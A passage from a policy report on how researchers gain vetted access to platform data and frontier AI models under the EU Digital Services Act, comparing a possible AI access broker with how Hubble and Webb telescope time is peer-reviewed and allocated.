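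Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the rejection. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal filing that a company might challenge in court. But two of the applicants had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure, so less experienced applicants would probably have struggled too. The Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026, the same month it rejected the application.

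### The record so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media companies. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official who said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer. Four months later there were still no approvals, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS.

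This record is poor, though it covers less than a year of a new procedure and the first applicants had little guidance. No applications had been approved, so there could be no disputes over orders, and the platforms' two grounds for objection and the mediation rules remained untested. Companies were already preparing, and Matheson, an Irish law firm, briefed its clients on what to expect.

The Commission, not the national coordinators, fines platforms that break the rules, by up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Its enforcement so far concerns public data. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly and handled applications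 badly. It had also refused researchers outside the EU (Tech Policy Press, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

Penalties did not settle the matter with X. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the company's plan in July 2026, although the board of national coordinators had found it inadequate overall. X then had six months to carry it out. Still, a broker backed by such penalties would be much stronger than Social Science One, which could only complain in public.

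On the public-data route, too, access depends heavily on who decides. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to Snurblog. The two companies receive different applications, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in strictness.

ChatGPT's designation will test how far Article 40 reaches into AI. OpenAI's duties begin in December 2026, four months after the designation. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services. A study of what ChatGPT tells users about elections would fit the law quite well. The imagined university team that wants to record a model's activations would have more trouble, because Article 40 covers data that a company holds, not experiments on its models. OpenAI could reply that the activations do not exist until the team runs the test. The Commission might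 eventually address this, since its evaluation of the Act will examine which services the law covers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

### The intermediary that never opened

Some people who worked on researcher access had wanted a specialist body between regulators, platforms and researchers. In 2021, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, formed a working group with members from universities, civil society and technology companies. The group drafted a code for sharing data lawfully and concluded that an independent intermediary was "critical to smooth functioning", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*.

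A second group of sixteen began designing the intermediary in May 2023. EDMO suggested that the intermediary could vet researchers and their proposals, review platforms' data and codebooks, and mediate disputes. It might also reduce the legal risk for platforms that shared data. Reviewing the data would have been especially useful, since Facebook had omitted half its American users from its data and the error went unnoticed for a long time.

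The money was meant to come from the platforms. EDMO's *Creating an Independent Intermediary Body to Facilitate Platform Research* (2023) cites the EU's 2022 code of practice on disinformation, in which Meta, Microsoft and others committed to giving vetted researchers data by developing and funding an independent body. But the code was voluntary, and Twitter (now X) left it the month the second group started work.

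EDMO (2024) describes a trial run in which a scholar acted as head of a mock intermediary and sought separate outside reviews of each proposal's data protection, ethics and scientific merit. The Irish and Dutch coordinators and data protection authorities from three countries took part.

When the Commission consulted on the delegated regulation, EDMO Ireland asked for a transparent body of independent experts. The final text allows coordinators to consult experts case by case but does not require them to, and it does not create a permanent body. EDMO's *Access to Data* still describes the intermediary as a future project, and nobody appears to have founded it. The coordinators now do the legal vetting without an independent organisation to help applicants prepare, check the data they receive or give a second opinion on doubtful cases.

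### How one gatekeeper narrows research

Reviewers who work together for years tend to develop similar ideas of what a good application looks like and to distrust anything else. Article 40 encourages this by requiring coordinators to decide whether the data are necessary for the study. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers warn that having to make very precise requests could stop them from finding risks nobody has anticipated. Both concerns are reasonable, but a single office that leaned towards the companies' view would exclude exploratory research on every platform it covered.

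A sole broker may also avoid offending the company whose data or models it needs. The Irish regulator has less reason to do this than a voluntary broker because it can issue orders. But platforms can sue it, so a regulator with limited staff has a reason to begin with the applications that are easiest to defend in court. Ireland's economy also depends heavily on these companies. No public evidence suggests that either the risk of lawsuits or this economic dependence has affected a decision.

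Uniform security rules exclude some researchers as well as some projects. The coordinator can adjust the terms to the sensitivity of the data, but Weller's talk described international information-security standards and data protection assessments as normal requirements. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection officer from the start. Unlike large universities, a small institute may employ none of these people. Researchers who want to compare platforms must also apply separately for each one.

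Finally, a researcher who thinks the gatekeeper made a mistake has no other body to turn to. The Dutch coordinator could not have approved the TikTok proposal, even if it had thought the proposal was good.

### What three brokers would change

Suppose one broker rejects a sound but unusual project 70% of the time. If three such brokers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343), so the project's chance of approval by at least one broker rises from 30% to 66%.

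The same arithmetic applies to wrongful approvals. If each of three brokers approves a dangerous project 5% of the time, the chance that all three refuse it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857. At least one approves it 14% of the time, nearly three times the rate for a single broker.

In a hypothetical case, 20 sound but unusual projects and two dangerous ones apply to every available broker each year. A single broker would approve six of the sound projects a year and one dangerous project every ten years. Three brokers would, between them, approve about 13 sound projects a year and one dangerous project every three and a half years. The seven extra studies a year would be worth the added risk if "dangerous" meant a leak that a developer could repair, but not if it meant the theft of a frontier model's weights.

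These figures assume that the brokers make mistakes independently. That is unlikely in a small field, where they would probably share some reviewers and copy one another's rules. One way to model this is to assume that all three decide some cases identically, because of a shared rule or reviewer, and decide the rest independently.

| Cases settled in common | All three reject a sound, unusual project | At least one approves a dangerous project |
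|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 14% |
| Half | 52% | 10% |
| All | 70% | 5% |

Shared rules therefore reduce both the benefit and the danger of having several brokers. In the case shown in the last row, researchers would fill in three forms and get the same answer each time.

Extra brokers also do little to reduce fear of the developer, and may make it worse if the developer can choose among them. Meta replaced ICPSR as the reviewer of applications for the Meta Content Library without giving a reason. A developer working with three voluntary brokers could offer its best access to the most agreeable one. To prevent this, a law or contract would have to guarantee all of them the same access.

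### Competing verifiers and shopping for leniency

Some proposals for AI assessment rely on competition. Under the model of independent verification organisations, a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers to check them. Each developer chooses and pays its own verifier. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), when Clark worked at OpenAI, and the non-profit Fathom now promotes the idea. Supporters mainly argue that competing firms will invent better tests faster than a government department would.

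Trying a second broker may rescue a researcher's good study, but letting developers try a second verifier may get an unsafe model approved. If each verifier independently has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, a developer that can try three has a 14% chance of getting it approved, and one that can try ten has a 40% chance. The danger is greater than this because verifiers that need customers may lower their standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage bonds could take their business to another credit-rating agency if the first was too strict.

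A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers and make developers disclose every failed attempt. It could also assign verifiers at random, as Gujarat did with pollution auditors, although verifiers would then no longer compete for customers. They could still compete on quality if the government gave more work to those whose results held up when somebody repeated the tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "assurance levels" for outside audits, ranging from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The labels would make it harder for a developer to present a light audit as a thorough one, but it could still look for the most lenient auditor at a given level. A research broker could similarly state what access each published study had, so that readers could tell whether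 the researchers had seen inside the model.

### One security check and several scientific boards

Brokers benefit from disagreeing about science, but not about who can be trusted with a model's internals. One security office could therefore serve several scientific boards, each with its own reviewers and funding. If the office wrongly clears 5% of dangerous projects, at most 5% will be approved, however many boards there are. If it also wrongly refuses 10% of sound projects, the unusual project's chance of approval is 0.9 × 0.66, or 59%, compared with 27% under one scientific board.

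Researchers would also save time, because the office could approve a laboratory once and let it work with any developer. Developers would have a single standard to negotiate over and less reason to do their own vetting.

Article 40 is already fairly close to this arrangement, which is a reason for caution. Many universities and funders choose the research, and applicants can attach a funder's scientific evaluation. The coordinator mainly checks whether the team meets the legal and security conditions. Yet this shared check has been the bottleneck, partly because the coordinator must also judge how much data the study needs.

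An AI security office would need a narrower job. It should decide whether the people, computers and methods are safe enough for the access level requested, and leave the scientific boards to judge the study's value. It would also need published standards for each access level and a deadline for its decisions. A team it refused should be able to ask a second set of cleared assessors to review the decision, and neither set should work for the developer whose model the team wants to study.

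## How telescope users share control of scarce observing time

Astronomers already run scientific boards of this kind. Every year, hundreds of them volunteer to judge which of their colleagues should use the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes, because astronomers request many times more observing time than is available. An AI broker would have to ration access to frontier models in a similar way.

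### NASA, the institute and the users

NASA built Hubble with the European Space Agency (ESA), and Webb with ESA and the Canadian Space Agency. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore manages both telescopes' research programmes under policies that NASA sets. The institute is not part of NASA. The Association of Universities for Research in Astronomy, a non-profit consortium, operates it, much as a university consortium runs the atmospheric research center in Colorado.

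Panels of astronomers rank the proposals, but STScI's director makes the final allocation of time and money, according to the institute's *JWST Peer Review Guide*. Institute staff also choose the panellists. In Webb's latest completed round, the director appears to have accepted every proposal the panels recommended, since the institute reports 254 recommended and 254 approved.

Each telescope also has a users' committee. Under STScI's *STUC Composition and Charter*, the director and NASA's project scientist together choose about twelve scientists to serve three-year terms on Hubble's committee. Astronomers can nominate themselves but don't vote. The committee sets its own agenda and sends written reports to both officials. Webb's committee works similarly, and its reports also go to the wider community, according to STScI's *JWST Users Committee (JSTUC)*. STScI's *The Report from the 20th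 JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available* (2026) lists the Webb committee's latest recommendations, which cover generative AI use and a form of peer review in which applicants judge one another's proposals.

These committees can only advise, and the director helps choose the people who comment on the director's work. But the public reports let other astronomers see when the institute ignores its users' advice. ICPSR's elected council has much more power because it approves the archive's budget.

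### A Webb proposal from deadline to result

A team that wanted 40 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope to study a distant planet's atmosphere would have had to apply by October 15, 2025, the deadline for the telescope's fifth annual round. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals, a record for any major observatory. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates Webb, disqualified 75, mostly for breaking rules on formatting, length or anonymity.

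The other 2,855 proposals went to 550 reviewers. Requests for up to 20 hours go to experts who grade them separately and never meet, while most requests above 130 hours go to two committees of panel chairs. The imagined team's request would go to one of 18 discussion panels. The panellists first graded proposals on their own, then met online for four days in February to discuss the top 30 to 35%. The director received the recommendations on March 5, 2026, and the institute announced the results on March 13, 149 days after the deadline.

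Only 254 Webb proposals succeeded, or 8.9%, and they received 8,009 of the 99,782 hours that astronomers had requested. Hubble is less competitive. *Hubble Cycle 33 Science Highlights* (Reid, Watkins and López-Morales, 2025) reports that 151 of 800 proposals succeeded, or 19%. In Hubble's next round, applicants requested about 7.5 times the time available, according to *HST Cycle 34* (Hamanowicz, 2026). Demand for Webb is still rising. In its sixth round, 3,639 proposals requested 18 times the 7,700 hours on offer, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*.

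Applicants know in advance how reviewers will judge their proposals. STScI's *HST Proposal Selection Procedures* sets out three equally weighted grades: the proposal's value to its own specialty, its value to other fields, and Hubble's suitability for the work. Rejected teams receive written comments on their proposal's strengths and weaknesses. STScI's *Proposal Feedback Comments* tells reviewers not to attribute a rejection to a minor mistake when other proposals were more compelling. It describes no appeal, so the normal remedy is to write a better proposal the next year.

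STScI's *General Observer Programs in Cycle 5* lists all the approved programmes with their abstracts, so anyone can check whether the same subjects keep winning time. For 28% of the awarded hours, teams get no period of exclusive use of their data, which go straight into a public archive.

### Urgent requests

NASA's *Policy 6* (2010) lets the director assign up to 10% of Webb's science programme outside the normal competition, for high-risk work or unexpected events, such as supernovae, that can't wait for the next annual deadline. Directors have also used discretionary time for large projects, including the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of very distant galaxies, according to STScI's *James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time*.

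Outside reviewers help the director decide on requests for discretionary time on JWST. According to STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals*, staff first check that a request is urgent, then send it to ideally four outside reviewers, who score it against a published scale. The process typically takes three weeks, or as little as five days in an emergency. A team can't use it to resubmit a rejected proposal unless something substantial has changed.

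An AI broker would need a similar reserve for studying a newly released model or a recent accident. Quick decisions leave more room for favouritism, so the cap and the outside reviewers would matter as much as the speed.

### Conflicts of interest

Reviewers in a small field often know the applicants. STScI's *Conflicts of Interest* bars them from judging proposals from close relatives, recent students or advisers, strong competitors or close collaborators. Actively co-writing three papers in three years counts as close collaboration, but belonging to the same huge consortium does not. Reviewers can't see who wrote a proposal, so they give the institute a list of people with whom they have conflicts, and staff check for matches. A reviewer with a conflict may not read or grade the proposal and leaves the meeting while the others discuss it.

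These rules may not remove all of a panellist's advantage. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) shows that panellists won 7 of the 28 proposals they submitted to their own panels (25%), but only 18 of the 215 they submitted to other panels (8%). If each of the 28 had the average 8.9% chance, seven or more would succeed only about 1% of the time. Better proposal writing probably doesn't explain the gap, because panellists' success rate in other panels was close to average. The figures cover only one year, and the two groups of proposals may have differed in size or subject. An AI broker could reduce the risk by always sending reviewers' own proposals to a panel they don't sit on.

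### Hiding applicants' names

Since 2018, Hubble has used dual-anonymous review, in which applicants and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Before then, only the reviewers were anonymous. Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, traces the change to a study by Neill Reid of the institute. Between 2001 and 2012, proposals led by men succeeded 23.5% of the time and those led by women 18.6%. The institute first tried removing the lead investigator's name from the list of team members, but Reid said that nothing changed.

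Under dual-anonymous review, applicants leave their names out of proposals and may not identify earlier work as their own. They describe their expertise in a separate document, which reviewers open only after ranking the proposals. An observer in each panel steers the discussion back to the science if reviewers start guessing who wrote a proposal.

In the first anonymous round, women succeeded 8.7% of the time and men 8.0%, compared with 13% and 24% the year before, according to Scientific American's *Hubble Telescope Test Inspires Changes at NASA to Combat Gender Bias*. With only 40 winners, moving one award from a woman to a man would have put men slightly ahead. The first three rounds together are more informative. Berkowitz reports that the gap between men's and women's success rates shrank from about five percentage points to about one. First-time lead investigators led 30% of the successful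 proposals, up from about 5% in the previous decade.

Johnson (2020), working with Jessica Kirk, examined individual reviewers' grades. Before the change to anonymous proposals, male reviewers rated proposals led by women significantly worse than those led by men, and afterwards they did not. This is better evidence than the overall success rates because it shows a change in the judgements that anonymity was meant to affect.

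Even so, a before-and-after comparison can't prove that anonymity caused the whole improvement, because other things changed too. STScI's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* calls the first anonymous round's timing and limited focus "one-offs". The mix of applicants may also have changed. Junior astronomers told the institute that anonymity might encourage them to lead proposals, and more applications from newcomers would raise their share of the winners even if each newcomer's chance of success stayed the same. Staff also infer applicants' genders from online searches, which introduces some errors.

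Seniority is another possible explanation for the gender gap. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) found that XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope, had gender outcomes comparable to Hubble's after Hubble began hiding applicants' names, even though XMM-Newton did not hide them. It also cites a study of the European Southern Observatory that attributed most of the gap there to men's greater average seniority, though the review process seemed to widen it. Later Hubble results in ESA's *Dual-Anonymous Proposal* show that the gap narrowed but did not disappear, and that women who earned their doctorates before 2000 did no better than before, or did worse.

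A stronger test would send the same proposals to two similar panels and show the applicants' names to only one. Finding out whether the panel without names chose better science would also require following the projects for years.

An AI broker should probably hide applicants' names from scientific reviewers anyway, because it takes little effort and may help a small university compete with a famous laboratory. The security office would still need the names, but it could check applicants without telling the reviewers who they are.

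### An accountability test for an AI broker

Telescope practices suggest a test that outsiders could apply to any AI broker using the broker's published records. Some of the standards below are stricter than the telescopes' own, because an AI developer has more reason to interfere than NASA does.

| Requirement | Telescope practice | Standard for an AI broker |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher seats | Self-nomination to an advisory committee | Researchers elect at least a third of the voting board, and developers can't block candidates |
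| Criteria | Published before each round | The same, with security standards for each access level |
| Reasons for refusal | Written strengths and weaknesses | Also whether science, security or a developer's objection decided the case |
| Appeal | None in the feedback guidance | A ruling within 30 days by people who took no part in the first decision |
| Turnaround | Dates announced in advance | Typical and longest waits, shown separately for each developer |
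| Developer vetoes | No equivalent | A count of each developer's refusals, delays and reductions in access, with the grounds |
| Right to publish | Data go to a public archive | Publication after a fixed review period that the developer can't extend |

The one-third share and the 30 days are matters of judgement, but a broker should commit to definite figures so that outsiders can tell when it misses them. The American trusted-partner scheme would fail the second requirement because it does not disclose its criteria.

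Everyone who recently submitted an eligible proposal should be able to vote for the researcher seats, whether or not it was accepted. If only successful applicants voted, the board would represent the people with the least reason to complain. Filling the seats by nomination instead would be simpler and might produce a better mix of skills, but then neither the broker's director nor those who pay for it should make the final choice.

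Appeals need a narrow scope. About 2,600 reviewed proposals received no award in Webb's fifth round, so if one team in ten had appealed, the institute would have had about 260 cases to hear. An AI broker could limit appeals to procedural mistakes, security refusals and a developer's claim that an experiment is impossible. A team that lost to better proposals could apply again.

STScI (2026) announced the dates for Webb's sixth round eight months before the deadline, so applicants could plan their work. Webb's five-month wait would be too long for many AI studies. The broker should measure the wait until researchers can use the model, since a developer could delay an approved project for months.

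Disclosing vetoes would help outsiders detect capture. Suppose a broker approves 25 projects at each of two developers. The first developer carries out 24, while the second carries out 10 and calls the other 15 technically infeasible. Each refusal might look reasonable on its own, but someone comparing the totals would ask why the second developer's systems could support so many fewer projects.

To protect researchers' right to publish, a broker could adopt the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on editorial control and redactions. A public archive adds protection, because suppressing one paper doesn't stop another team from finding the same result in the data. An AI broker could similarly archive the prompts, measurements and code from its projects, except for material that would help an attacker.

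### Limits of the comparison

Researchers may favour their own fields. The Webb telescope's panels can't take hours from one another directly, because each starts with a share proportional to the hours its applicants request. This prevents a powerful field from outvoting the others, but it also favours fields that are already large. In an AI broker, specialists in loss of control over AI could outnumber those who study bias and win both the elections and most of the money. The broker could reserve some seats and part of its budget for neglected subjects.

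An AI broker's choices also matter to people other than researchers. If it neglects medical chatbots, patients may suffer harm that nobody has studied, whereas few people outside astronomy lose anything when a telescope panel prefers galaxies to stars. Patients, workers and other members of the public should therefore help set the broker's priorities, even if scientists judge the experiments.

A broker can't publish every security reason for a refusal, because telling a rejected team exactly which weakness it might have exposed could help a thief. The broker could instead publish the general category of the refusal and leave the details to the cleared assessors who hear the appeal. Some restrictions need no secrecy. For example, NASA's limits on bilateral work with China affect certain Webb proposals, and applicants can read the rule before they apply.

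The biggest difference between telescopes and AI models is commercial. NASA doesn't lose customers because of what Webb finds. The institute that runs the telescope wants important discoveries but has little reason to prefer one answer to another, so astronomers can accept its technical review of approved proposals fairly easily. An AI developer that reviews an experiment on its own model may lose sales because of the result, so a broker needs its own engineers to check any claim by the developer that the experiment is infeasible.
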